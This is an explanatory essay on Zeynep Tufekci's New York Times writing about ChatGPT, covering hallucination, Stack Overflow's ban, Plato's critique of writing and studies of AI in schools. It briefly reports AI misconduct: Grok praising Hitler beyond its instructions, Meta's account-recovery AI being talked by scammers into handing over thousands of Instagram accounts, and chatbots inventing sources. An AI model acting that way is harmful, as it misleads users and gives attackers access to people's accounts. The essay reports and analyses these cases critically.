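# Zeynep Tufekci's early New York Times writing on ChatGPT and generative AI

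## What Tufekci wrote about ChatGPT, and when

Zeynep Tufekci is a Turkish-American sociologist and an opinion columnist for The New York Times. Her column *What Would Plato Say About ChatGPT?* (Tufekci, 2022) appeared on 15 December 2022, fifteen days after OpenAI released the chatbot. In it, she asked what such a program would do to readers, students and schools. The column is her main early statement in the newspaper on generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce new text, images, sound or video. The fullest account of her views from the following year is an interview.

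Tufekci worked as a computer programmer before she turned to social science. She studied the social impact of technology for her doctorate at the University of Texas, and her book *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) is about protest movements that organise online. The pandemic brought her a much wider readership. In March 2020, while US health officials were telling people they did not need masks, she wrote in the Times that masks did prevent the spread of the virus. A few weeks later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reversed its advice, and one of its senior scientists told the newspaper that her writing had been key to the decision. This account comes from *Introducing Times Opinion's newest columnist* (Kingsbury, 2021), in which Kathleen Kingsbury, the paper's Opinion editor, was presenting a new hire and had reason to be generous. Kingsbury also quoted the media columnist Ben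 Smith, who had written that Tufekci "quietly made a habit of being right on the big things". In 2022 Tufekci was a Pulitzer finalist for columns on the pandemic and American culture, described in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* citation as "insightful, often prescient". She is now a professor at Princeton.

### What OpenAI released, and how it produces an answer

OpenAI announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) described a conversational model that was free to use during a "research preview" and let users follow up on a reply by asking for more detail or objecting to a mistake.

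ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, the model calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that could follow. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The late 2022 version did not look facts up. This hardly matters for a sentence that begins "The capital of France is", because the most likely next word is also the correct one. But if the question is about the birth year of a minor official who appears in the training text once or not at all, the model still has a probability for each possible year, the software still picks one, and the resulting sentence reads just as smoothly as the one about Paris.

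A model that only continues text is not yet a good assistant, so OpenAI further trained a model from its GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which scores a reply by how much a trainer would probably like it. The company then adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, pushes the system towards replies that people approve of, which are often but not always true. OpenAI said ChatGPT was long-winded partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

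The launch post put another fault at the top of its list of limitations. ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", which researchers call hallucinations. OpenAI explained why this was hard to fix:

- Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to score replies against.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could have answered correctly.
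- The sample conversations reflected what the human trainers knew, whereas the ideal reply depends on what the model knows. A model that imitates a person stating a fact, without having the fact, learns to make a confident statement anyway.

The extra training helped. In OpenAI's example, a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT, an older, related model, replied that Columbus had come and was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506. But OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT could fail to answer a question and then get it right after a slight rewording, so a user could learn fairly little about the model's abilities from a single good or bad reply.

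Tufekci has since described the mechanism in similar terms, writing in a passage quoted by the blogger Simanaitis (2026) that AI systems generate answers "based not on truth or reasoning" but on probable connections. Her December 2022 column, at least in its syndicated form, does not explain the mechanism. She reported that ChatGPT gave her some very good answers and some that were plausible but wrong, and noted that its makers warned of this problem.

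### The column and its shortened version

The Japan Times republished Tufekci's New York Times column on 16 December 2022, and the English edition of the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat also ran it.

Tufekci argued that ChatGPT was "a significant advancement" and more than another round of hype, though it could mislead anyone who did not already know the subject. She concluded that the ability to tell true statements from merely plausible ones would become more valuable, and that schools should teach it using ChatGPT instead of trying to police the tool's use. Whether that would improve education or divide it further would depend on whether schools with less money got the teachers they needed for this. She also argued that societies would owe something to people whose skills the technology overtook, since it would soon transform many occupations.

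That last point is missing from the Asharq Al-Awsat text, which is shorter than the original. It ends with Tufekci's remark that we would be wrong to resist a process "that allows us to gather information more easily". The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on the internet and society where Tufekci is a faculty associate, quotes the same sentence and the one that follows it in the Times. There she notes that societies eventually responded to mechanisation with a public safety net, a shorter working week and a minimum wage. She then calls for policies that let more people "live with dignity as a basic right", even if their skills "have been superseded".

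The cut changes the column more than its length suggests. In the shorter, syndicated version, Tufekci predicts upheaval at work, proposes remedies only for schools, and ends rather breezily on the convenience of new tools. In the original, she goes straight from the comparison with writing to a demand for social policy. Someone who read only the syndicated version could reasonably but wrongly conclude that she had forgotten the workers.

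### What she published in 2023

Her next Times columns were about other subjects. On 31 December 2022 she wrote about the mass flight cancellations at Southwest Airlines, which she blamed on technical debt, the problems that build up when an organisation keeps putting off repairs to old software. A column on Prince Harry's memoir and the British tabloids followed. By 3 February 2023 she had turned to bird flu, warning in a column excerpted in Political Wire's *An Even Deadlier Pandemic Could Soon Be Here* (2023) that the H5N1 strain had probably begun to spread among farmed minks in Spain. The next day, Tufekci looked back over these subjects in her newsletter post *Who should worry about H5N1?* (2023). The post mentions "generative artificial intelligence programs like ChatGPT" in one phrase of a list that also includes the royals and technical debt, and nearly all the rest is about viruses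 and tabloids.

Tufekci appears to have published no Times column in 2023 that was mainly about generative AI, though the evidence is decent but not conclusive. A dated list of her work at the Berkman Klein Center has no Times pieces between the Southwest column and an article in the journal *Nature* the following May. But the list is clearly a selection, because it omits the bird flu and Prince Harry columns. A column on another subject that included a paragraph about AI could also easily have been missed.

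The *Nature* article of 17 May 2023, which Tufekci wrote with Joseph Bak-Coleman and James Mickens, comes closest to a written statement on AI from that year, though its subject is digital technology in general. They proposed an international panel modelled on the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary, *Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms* (2023), the panel would represent UN member states, gather the evidence on new information technologies, and identify where companies disclose too little for anyone to judge the effects. Generative AI seems to have had a small part in the argument. An apparent paraphrase of the article in Technology Times gives it half a sentence, on its power to undermine people's ideas of proof and evidence. The other half is about the biases that older kinds of algorithm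 can bring into criminal justice.

Tufekci wrote little about ChatGPT in its first months: one column of about a thousand words, a passing mention in a newsletter, and part of an article on a broader subject. Interviews fill some of the gap for 2023, but spoken answers are a different kind of evidence from a column that she drafted and an editor checked. The phrases "plausibility engine" and "artificial good-enough intelligence" sum up her position well, but they date from 2025, and reading them into the 2022 column would make it look more developed than it was.

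### The Times opinion pages in early 2023

While Tufekci wrote about other subjects, the Times opinion section published a good deal about AI, and its pieces from March and April 2023 provide context for hers.

On 8 March, the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull attacked the whole approach in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023). They argued that such programs only describe and predict, whereas real intelligence can explain, for example, why an apple falls and what would have happened without gravity. They allowed that the programs might help with computer code or rhymes for light verse, but otherwise found "ineradicable defects" in them.

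Chomsky and his co-authors were looking at much the same product as Tufekci, and they too saw that it mixed truth with falsehood. But they derived most of the limits they described from a theory of language. They predicted that a program might misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", but did not report trying it on ChatGPT (the one test they printed was a conversation about the ethics of making Mars habitable). Tufekci asked the program about hacked documents, cryptocurrency and democratic decline, and wrote that many of the answers were "cogent, well reasoned and clear". The case made by Chomsky and his co-authors also depends on the machine never coming to understand. Tufekci's argument assumes much less, because readers need the skill to check a machine that writes well and is sometimes wrong, whether or not it understands anything.

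On 24 March, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, compared AI to an aeroplane that half its engineers think has at least a 10 percent chance of crashing. The figure in their essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), came from a 2022 survey of more than 700 researchers, half of whom put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster from future AI at 10 percent or more. The three writers wanted world leaders to gain time before AI that had mastered language could "hack" the foundations of civilisation.

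The harms Tufekci named in her column are on a smaller scale: students handing in essays they don't understand, monitoring software accusing the innocent, and a widening gap between rich and poor schools. Harari and his co-authors feared that humanity would end up in Plato's cave, taking illusions for reality with no way out. Tufekci also used Plato, quoting his complaint about writing. She granted that part of it fitted ChatGPT, but said he had been wrong to treat the written word as an enemy. *Words, Words, Words*, in The American Scholar, cites her column in answering "not necessarily" to the question of whether things are really so dire for those still teaching the humanities.

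Timing may explain some of the difference in tone. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in mid-March 2023, and Harari and his co-authors were writing about systems of that power. Tufekci had seen only the first ChatGPT. Timing can't explain why Chomsky and his co-authors were far more dismissive than she was, since they also published before GPT-4 came out.

On 16 April, the columnist Ezra Klein reported in The New York Times' *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them* (2023) that people in the industry were asking the government to slow them down, because no company could slow down alone. He objected that the European Union's draft AI law regulated particular uses, such as grading papers or hiring, when a model like GPT-4 could serve almost any use. His priorities included research into how the models work inside, tighter security, compulsory testing and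 legal liability for developers. Tufekci made no such proposals in her December 2022 column, where she asked for changes from schools and the welfare state but not from OpenAI. The *Nature* proposal, a month after Klein's column, brought her closer to his position, though she and her co-authors first wanted better evidence about what the technology was doing.

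## Convincing answers that the reader cannot check

In the December 2022 column, Tufekci judged ChatGPT by trying it out. Tufekci found its answers on journalists' use of hacked material, cryptocurrency regulation and democratic backsliding in the United States cogent, and its articles comparable to good high school essays. Tufekci got plausible but wrong answers on "trickier topics or more complicated concepts".

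This was an informal test. Tufekci printed none of the answers, did not say how many questions she asked, and gave no example of an error, so her readers couldn't tell how bad or how frequent the failures were. The three questions she named also suited the program, because people have written a great deal about all of them, none has a single correct answer, and a student can write a decent essay on cryptocurrency regulation without stating many facts that a teacher could check. They were also close to her own work on technology and politics, so she was better placed than most readers to catch a mistake.

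Tufekci's main worry was that most readers would not already know the answer or the field, and so could fall for what she called "a high-quality intellectual snow job".

### Why the burden falls on those who know least

People judge a text on an unfamiliar subject largely by whether it is clear, specific and confident. This works tolerably well with human writers, because a student who has skipped the reading tends to write vaguely. An LLM writes equally smoothly whether or not it has the facts, so readers can no longer use these qualities to judge whether it is right. They can check the answer themselves if they already know it, but then they had little reason to ask. Otherwise they must do the research that the program was supposed to save them.

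An academic writing on the group blog Crooked Timber encountered this problem a few weeks after Tufekci's column. *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education* (2023) praises a "lovely short essay" by ChatGPT on a medieval philosophical tale by Ibn Tufayl, then describes how often the program made things up, including publications under the academic's own name. The academic could spot the fake publications without research, but a student putting together a reading list would have had to search a library catalogue for each title, and might have assumed that the catalogue was incomplete.

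Tufekci's 2022 column leaves out questions that are hard to answer but easy to check. Someone who asks for the title of a half-remembered film will often recognise it on sight, and someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it on a few rows. In such cases, a person with no expertise can use an unreliable source quite safely. Tufekci made these cases a large part of her argument in 2026.

Tufekci drew on the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon to explain how fluent errors would affect the value of knowledge. Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so attention becomes scarcer and more valuable as information becomes abundant. Tufekci applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT, arguing that if plausible answers take almost no effort to produce, the ability to pick out the true ones becomes "precious".

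The reasoning is sound, but discernment is harder to acquire than attention, which everyone has some of and can direct as they choose. Judging an answer about drug interactions takes some knowledge of pharmacology. A sceptical reader without it will know that the answer might be wrong but won't be able to tell whether it is. "Precious" is also ambiguous, because a skill can become more useful to everyone without anyone paying more for it.

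### Stack Overflow

Tufekci's one example from outside her own test was Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Its moderators temporarily banned ChatGPT answers within about a week of the chatbot's release. According to Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*, they had found that the answers were wrong too often, "typically look like they might be good", and were very easy to produce. Many people posted them without the expertise or willingness to check them first. The moderators said they would impose sanctions for ChatGPT answers even if the posts were otherwise acceptable.

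The ban makes sense in Simon's terms. A user could generate a wrong answer in seconds, while a volunteer might need several minutes to work out what was wrong. A site like this has a limited number of competent volunteers, so even a moderately unreliable source can overwhelm them if it produces answers fast enough.

Programming is a slightly odd example for Tufekci to use, because programmers can run code and see whether it works. Wrong answers were hard to spot mainly for people who read them without trying the code. By 2026 she was citing coding as the leading example of work in which a machine can catch a model's errors. The two uses are compatible, because a test catches errors only if it is run. In 2022 a person had to copy the code out of the chat window and test it, whereas today's coding agents run the code themselves, read the error message and try again.

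*Unraveling the Impact* studies the effects of Stack Overflow's ban by comparing the site with AskProgramming, a forum on Reddit. After the ban, Stack Overflow's users wrote longer and more complex answers than the Reddit users, and their answers received more upvotes. But people posted fewer questions and answers on the site, and fewer newcomers contributed. The study found support for these results in a separate natural experiment, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. Upvotes are imperfect evidence of accuracy, since the moderators were complaining about wrong answers that looked good.

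The temporary policy remained in place after the company signed a partnership with OpenAI in 2024 and later introduced its own "AI Assist" feature. The month after that launch, Futurism's *Stack Underflow* reported that the site still banned people from using generative AI to answer questions.

The site itself has shrunk almost to nothing as a place to ask. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these monthly counts of new questions:

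| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

ChatGPT can't fully explain the decline, since the count had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed. Many users blame moderators who closed questions quickly and a harsh tone towards beginners. But the count took more than eight years to fall by half, then fell by more than four fifths in the next two years, which is hard to explain without chatbots.

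The people best able to judge an answer seem to be leaving online communities fastest. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a study by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland, who followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were leaving disproportionately. In a statement that Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces, a senior vice president at Stack Overflow said that 64 percent of respondents to its developer survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also ask more advanced questions and come to verify AI answers. Some surely do, but with fewer than a thousand questions a month, the number of advanced questions could easily have fallen even if their share has grown.

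Stack Overflow let beginners rely on experts' judgement. As Cornelißen points out, an answer there was public and dated, and came with objections and notes that it had stopped working in a later version of the software. A chatbot's answer is private, so other people are unlikely to correct it. Tufekci may have been right that discernment would become precious, but in 2022 she did not foresee that people might stop supplying it for free.

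### "Plausibility engines"

Two and a half years later, in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Three days after that, in *Musk's Chatbot Started Spouting Nazi Propaganda. That's Not the Scariest Part*, Tufekci (2025) described the underlying problem by calling LLMs "plausibility engines" that process huge amounts of data and produce whatever output seems most plausible. She wrote that they are neither truth seekers nor reasoning machines.

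In the column, which a Washington State newspaper reprinted as *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*, Tufekci argued that cleaner data would not solve the problem, because a model trained only on the best peer-reviewed science would still produce merely plausible output. That much is correct, since a model could learn from two true sentences, one saying that drug A treats asthma and the other that drug B treats eczema, and then write that drug A treats eczema, which is false but reads just as well.

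Grok's outburst fits Tufekci's other theme, that companies can only nudge their models, better than it illustrates the problem of answers readers cannot check, because nobody needs expertise to see what is wrong with praise for Hitler. xAI, Musk's AI company, had added a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok went far beyond that instruction. Tufekci also cited a failure in the opposite direction, when Google's Gemini, under instructions to avoid making everyone white and male, drew Black Nazis and female popes. The link to the 2022 column is a passing remark that the output can be "tremendously useful, especially at the hands of an expert".

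On 30 June 2026 she went further, in a column titled *The Unstoppable Force of A.I. Hype Is Meeting One Immovable Fact*. The fact in the title is that LLMs do not test whether their outputs are correct and will "never be able to on their own". When a model hallucinates, she argued, the technology is working as designed. The text in Oman Observer's *Don't get misled about AI, stop freaking out* (2026) adds that LLMs therefore can't do most human jobs without occasional disasters, and that no upgrade will change this. She made an exception for verifiable domains such as coding, where an automatic check can tell right output from wrong, but not for surgery, customer service or teaching fourth grade.

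"Designed" is a little unfair, since companies train their models to hallucinate less. She seems to mean that the same process produces both true and false answers, so there is no separate faulty part for an engineer to find and replace. That is a reasonable description of a model working alone.

The words "on their own" are an important qualification, however. Later in the column, Tufekci wrote that companies are building "digital cages", rule-based software that surrounds a model and checks its results. She granted that these could, in theory, make most human jobs more like coding. If so, the limits of the bare model are much weaker evidence about employment than her headline suggests, because employers buy the model together with its tools and checks.

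### The stolen Instagram accounts

Tufekci's main example in June 2026 was Meta, which owns Instagram. In March the company announced that an AI system would help users who were locked out of their accounts. Scammers got the system to give them more than 20,000 Instagram accounts, including that of the Obama White House. According to Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its 'AI' Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026), the hackers did little more than use software to appear to be in the account holder's region and ask for access.

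She wrote that such incidents "aren't the result of coding errors". The New York Times's news report, which a forum user reposted as *In A.I. Blunder, More Than 34,000 Instagram Accounts Were Attacked* (marble falls, 2026), attributes the takeovers to a bug in Meta's AI software, which Meta said it had fixed. (Its higher figure may include attacks that failed.) Both descriptions could be partly right. A language model can't identify who is typing, and its tendency to accept a convincing story comes from how it works. But ordinary software can verify whether a person controls the email address registered to an account, and has done so for decades. If Meta let the model hand over accounts without such a check, an engineer could add one without improving the model. Scammers also talk human support staff into giving up accounts, which is one reason companies have these checks.

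The example therefore supports only the conclusion that a company should not let an LLM take a consequential action based on a conversation alone, which is narrower than her conclusion. It also makes customer service partly a verifiable domain, although she had excluded it from those domains.

Simanaitis quotes a passage, missing from the Oman reprint, about a case closer to the 2022 argument. Air Canada's chatbot mistakenly promised a customer a refund, and the customer sued and won. Like the reader Tufekci had described, he asked because he did not know the rule, and so had no reason to doubt the reply. The airline argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument in 2024, in effect making the company, rather than the customer, responsible for checking the chatbot's answers.

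### How often the answers are wrong

None of Tufekci's columns gives an error rate. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the larger attempts to measure an error rate. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages, and assessed more than 3,000 answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing and context. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. About 20 percent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, and 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect sources.

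The sourcing figure matters most for Tufekci's argument. Unlike the ChatGPT of 2022, these assistants could search the web and cite what they found, which ought to help a reader who lacks expertise. A wrong citation doesn't give that help and may be worse than none, because readers are likely to assume that a link supports the sentence. The study also needed professional journalists to find the errors.

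The figures are a limited guide to how the assistants perform now. The broadcasters collected the answers in the early summer of 2025 from free versions of the products, and models have improved a great deal since then. News is also a hard subject for a system whose training ended months earlier. The average is a poor measure of any particular product because the assistants differed widely. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant.

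### Proofs and diagnoses

Some of the clearest evidence against the description "not reasoning machines" comes from mathematics. As early as 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The company explained in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (July 2024) that AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language precise enough for a small program to check that each step follows from earlier ones. If any step fails, the program rejects the proof, however persuasive it looks to a person.

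Checking a proof by computer removes nearly all of the burden that worried Tufekci. A reader who can't follow the proof can still rely on the result, provided that the formal statement accurately expresses the claim being proved. In AlphaProof's case, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

Tufekci's exception for verifiable domains covers all this, but it explains why the results can be trusted better than it explains the ability behind them. A checker can reject bad proofs, but someone or something still has to come up with a good one. A year after AlphaProof, Google DeepMind reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (July 2025) that a version of Gemini had solved five of the six problems at the next Olympiad without using Lean. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and the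 contest's own graders marked them. The claim that such a system can only assess which answers are probable may be true of each word it writes, but it is a poor guide to what the system can do.

Changes in training are part of the explanation. OpenAI complained in its launch post for ChatGPT that reinforcement learning had no source of truth. Developers have since supplied one for mathematics and code by rewarding models for solutions that pass an automatic check. These models still predict text, but they have been trained for correctness as well as human approval.

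Medicine fits the exception less well. In 2025 Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and 21 physicians from the United States and Britain on simulated cases that required them to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. According to the company's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (June 2025), the system at its best correctly diagnosed 85.5 percent of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The physicians, who could not consult colleagues or textbooks, averaged 20 percent.

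A researcher can mark these answers because the correct diagnosis is already on file. In a clinic nobody has that file, and confirmation may come weeks later or never, so diagnosis is not a verifiable domain in Tufekci's sense. The system did far better than the doctors anyway. This is a real problem for her 2026 argument, which moves from "no automatic check exists" to "the machine can't do the job without skidding into disaster". Human doctors work without an automatic check too, and in this study they were wrong more often. (Her own medical example was surgery, which takes a good deal more than a correct diagnosis.)

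The study weakens the 2022 argument much less. Even at its best, the system was wrong about one time in seven, and a patient would not be able to tell when. Patients can't check a doctor either, but a doctor can be sued or lose their licence, and colleagues may notice a pattern of mistakes. Arrangements like these have always let people rely on experts they can't check. Such arrangements are only starting to appear for chatbots, and the Air Canada ruling is one example.

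Tufekci's comparison of ChatGPT's work to a good high school essay is out of date now that AI systems solve Olympiad problems. Her observation that it failed on trickier topics is also much less useful as a rule of thumb. In 2022, a reader could reasonably trust ChatGPT on simple matters and doubt it on hard ones. Now a system may excel at a hard problem whose answer can be checked and still cite the wrong source for a simple statement about yesterday's news.

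Her account of the reader's position has held up much better, and more accurate models could even make part of that position worse. If one answer in five contains a serious error, a reader who checks answers at random will find an error after about five checks on average and learn to be careful. If the rate is one in a hundred, it takes about a hundred checks, and most people will stop checking long before that. The remaining errors are also likely to be the hardest to see.

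## Plato, student essays and unequal schools

Most of Tufekci's December 2022 column is about students, who do not yet know the subjects they ask a chatbot about. She approached their problem through a story Plato told some 2,400 years ago about the invention of writing.

### Plato's complaint about writing

The story comes near the end of Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue between Socrates and his friend Phaedrus. Theuth, an old Egyptian god who has already invented arithmetic, astronomy and dice, offers writing to King Thamus and promises that it will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that people who trust written marks will stop using their memories and will have "the show of wisdom without the reality".

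Tufekci agreed with Plato's charge of sham wisdom and thought it applied both to ChatGPT's plausible mistakes and to students who hand in essays they don't understand. But she thought Plato "erred by thinking that memory itself is a goal". In her view, people memorise facts to use them in analyses and arguments, and nobody needs to learn the 12,000 lines of the *Odyssey* by heart once they are in a book.

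This reading fits the first half of Thamus's speech better than the rest of the dialogue. He complains about memory because he thinks that readers will be "hearers of many things and will have learned nothing". Socrates then adds an objection of his own: a piece of writing "always gives one unvarying answer" to any question, and can't defend itself against a reader who misunderstands it. He prefers knowledge in the mind of a learner who can explain and defend it. He even allows a wise man to write for amusement and to keep reminders for his old age. So Plato wanted something close to what Tufekci wants from an essay, namely a person who can make an argument and stand behind it. (Elsewhere he treats learning itself as a kind of recollection, so memory did matter to him, but this has little to do with reciting Homer.)

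Robert Zaretsky of the University of Houston made a similar objection in The American Scholar. He argued that the myth makes no sense apart from the rest of the dialogue, which is about how unscripted conversation is better than writing. In Front Porch Republic's *Centering Humanity in the Age of the Chatbot*, the historian Matthew Smith sided with Plato on memory. Smith granted that Athens flourished with the alphabet but, unlike Tufekci, thought people lost something vital when they handed their memories over to writing.

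### Storing an argument and composing one

Even if Tufekci is right about Plato, the analogy probably does not support her conclusion. Writing stores what someone has already thought, and a student who finds an argument in a book still has to judge it and work out how to use it. ChatGPT composes the argument for the student, and composing is what Tufekci says essays teach. She lists researching a topic, judging claims, synthesising knowledge and expressing it clearly and persuasively.

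By Tufekci's own reasoning, people could safely give up memorising because it was only a means to analysis and argument. ChatGPT can also produce the analysis and argument, so the alphabet's success is weak evidence that students can safely rely on it. Her description of ChatGPT as a way to "gather information more easily" omits this ability.

One of Plato's criticisms of writing does not apply to ChatGPT. In an essay for the John Templeton Foundation, the philosopher Elay Shech points out that a reader can question an LLM, ask for its reasons and demand sources, so it resembles a Platonic dialogue more than a book does. But Socrates wanted the learner to be able to defend the argument. Students get some practice at this when they ask a chatbot to find weaknesses in their drafts, but not when they ask it to write the drafts for them.

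### The flipped classroom

Tufekci thought that the finished school essay has little value, "proud parents putting good grades on the fridge aside", and that students learn from writing it. In an ordinary course they hear a lecture in class, then research and write at home, where a chatbot can do all the work. She proposed the flipped classroom, in which students watch recorded lectures and do their research at home, then write in class under supervision.

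A teacher would set a complicated topic and let students use ChatGPT for research. Students would bring its output to class as notes, check with the teacher's help whether the notes were true and reliable, and build their own essays from the parts that passed. Tufekci hoped that their arguments would become better and more complex. She also saw that this would take more teachers, since each student would need detailed feedback.

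She compared this use of ChatGPT with calculators, which students in advanced mathematics classes may use to skip "tedious, previously mastered steps". A student who uses a calculator for long division has usually learned long division first, but a fourteen-year-old has not yet mastered judging claims or synthesising knowledge, and these are hardly the tedious parts of an essay. The comparison therefore supports keeping chatbots away from students until they can write a decent essay alone, which is stricter than what Tufekci proposed.

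Zaretsky expected students to reject the flipped classroom. In three decades of teaching, he had met fewer and fewer students who could write a clear thesis or wanted to learn how. He preferred to revive live discussion, though he admitted that the ancient model would not scale up. Smith also wanted more oral debate, along with close reading and another look at the "blue book", the booklet in which American students write exams by hand. Blue books and Tufekci's flipped classroom both have students write where a teacher can see them, but Smith thought the solution might be less technology.

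### Experiments on AI and learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

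The researchers varied only the practice period. Some classes had their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. Adding the estimated effects to the average marks of the classes without AI gives roughly these results:

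| Help during practice | Practice mark out of 100 | Exam mark out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 64 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48 percent and lowered exam marks by 17 percent. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only about half the time. But the researchers concluded that students' use of it as a crutch did more harm than its mistakes. The students did not notice that they had learned less.

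This happened in a classroom with a teacher and another member of staff present, so moving the work into school does not by itself protect students. But the adults were there to keep students off other websites, whereas Tufekci wanted teachers to question the chatbot's output with the class. Also, the experiment was on mathematics, and students took the exam minutes after the practice.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, came closer to her proposal. In spring 2025, 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont spent up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and writing an essay on it. The researchers let half of them use AI. All of them then took a test without it, and came back a week later for another test and another essay, again without AI. Those who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage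 points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second. Graders also rated their later, unaided essays somewhat higher, although neither of the results from the second week clears the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. (The abstract of the July version of the paper said that essay quality changed little.)

Chat logs may explain why the result was so different from the Turkish one. Most users asked the chatbot to explain things, and their advantage on the test lasted. The few who had it do the work handed in much better essays on the day, but a week later their advantage had vanished. This pattern fits Tufekci's distinction between using AI for research and having it write the essay. However, the second group was only 9 percent of AI users, or about half a dozen people, and students chose for themselves how to use the tool. They also had to stay at least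 50 minutes, so they gained little by rushing, and those allowed AI spent about as long on the task as the others.

Homework is different, because students who finish early are free to do something else. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary students in a county in central China for up to 30 months, comparing those who took up AI with those who did not. Six months after students started using AI, their homework marks had risen by 18 percent, their time on each assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, and their marks in closed-book exams had dropped by 20 percent. About four fifths of established users finished faster than the quickest students without AI, which looks very much like copying. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users also did about as well in exams.

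The study did not randomly assign students to use AI, and it relied on their own reports of when they started. The drop in exam marks was 1.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely students' marks are spread). That is enormous for education, and it would be wise to wait for a replication before trusting the exact size. But the two groups had almost identical marks before AI arrived, so the result is hard to dismiss altogether.

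### Schools with fewer resources

Tufekci's first warning was about inequality. She feared that in schools without enough teachers, some students would turn in AI essays "without obtaining useful skills or really knowing what they have written". She wrote that if AI made education more valuable for some and worse for others, it would break public education's promise of betterment.

The first half of this looks right. Students do hand in work they have learned little from, and the Chinese results suggest that this is common. The evidence that it widens the gap between students is more mixed. In China, exam marks fell most for the strongest third of students, by 24 percent, compared with 16 percent for the weakest third. That narrows the gap, but only by pulling the best students down. In Turkey, AI narrowed the gap during practice but not in the exam.

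Other research is consistent with what Tufekci expected. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?*, which combines 29 experiments and quasi-experiments, found that students who were good at managing their own learning gained about three times as much from AI as those who were not. The Middlebury students, who did well with an ordinary chatbot, averaged 1386 on the SAT college admissions test, far above the US average.

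Teachers' use of AI can affect students too. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave an AI tool to randomly chosen teachers in a chain of Turkish schools. Most used it to prepare lectures, syllabuses and exercises. Their students' motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, a small effect. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, the harm was greatest for students whose teachers had been weaker to begin with, and those students also scored lower on final exams. If weaker teachers are more common in poorer schools, the same tool would do more harm there.

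None of these studies compares rich schools with poor ones, so Tufekci's prediction remains plausible but unproven. It also doesn't have to come true everywhere. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI helped disadvantaged students manage their learning when its designers barred it from giving answers. GPT Tutor similarly avoided the harm done by GPT Base. A chatbot that gives hints costs far less than extra teachers, although teachers in Turkey had to write the solutions and notes that made it work.

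### Detection software

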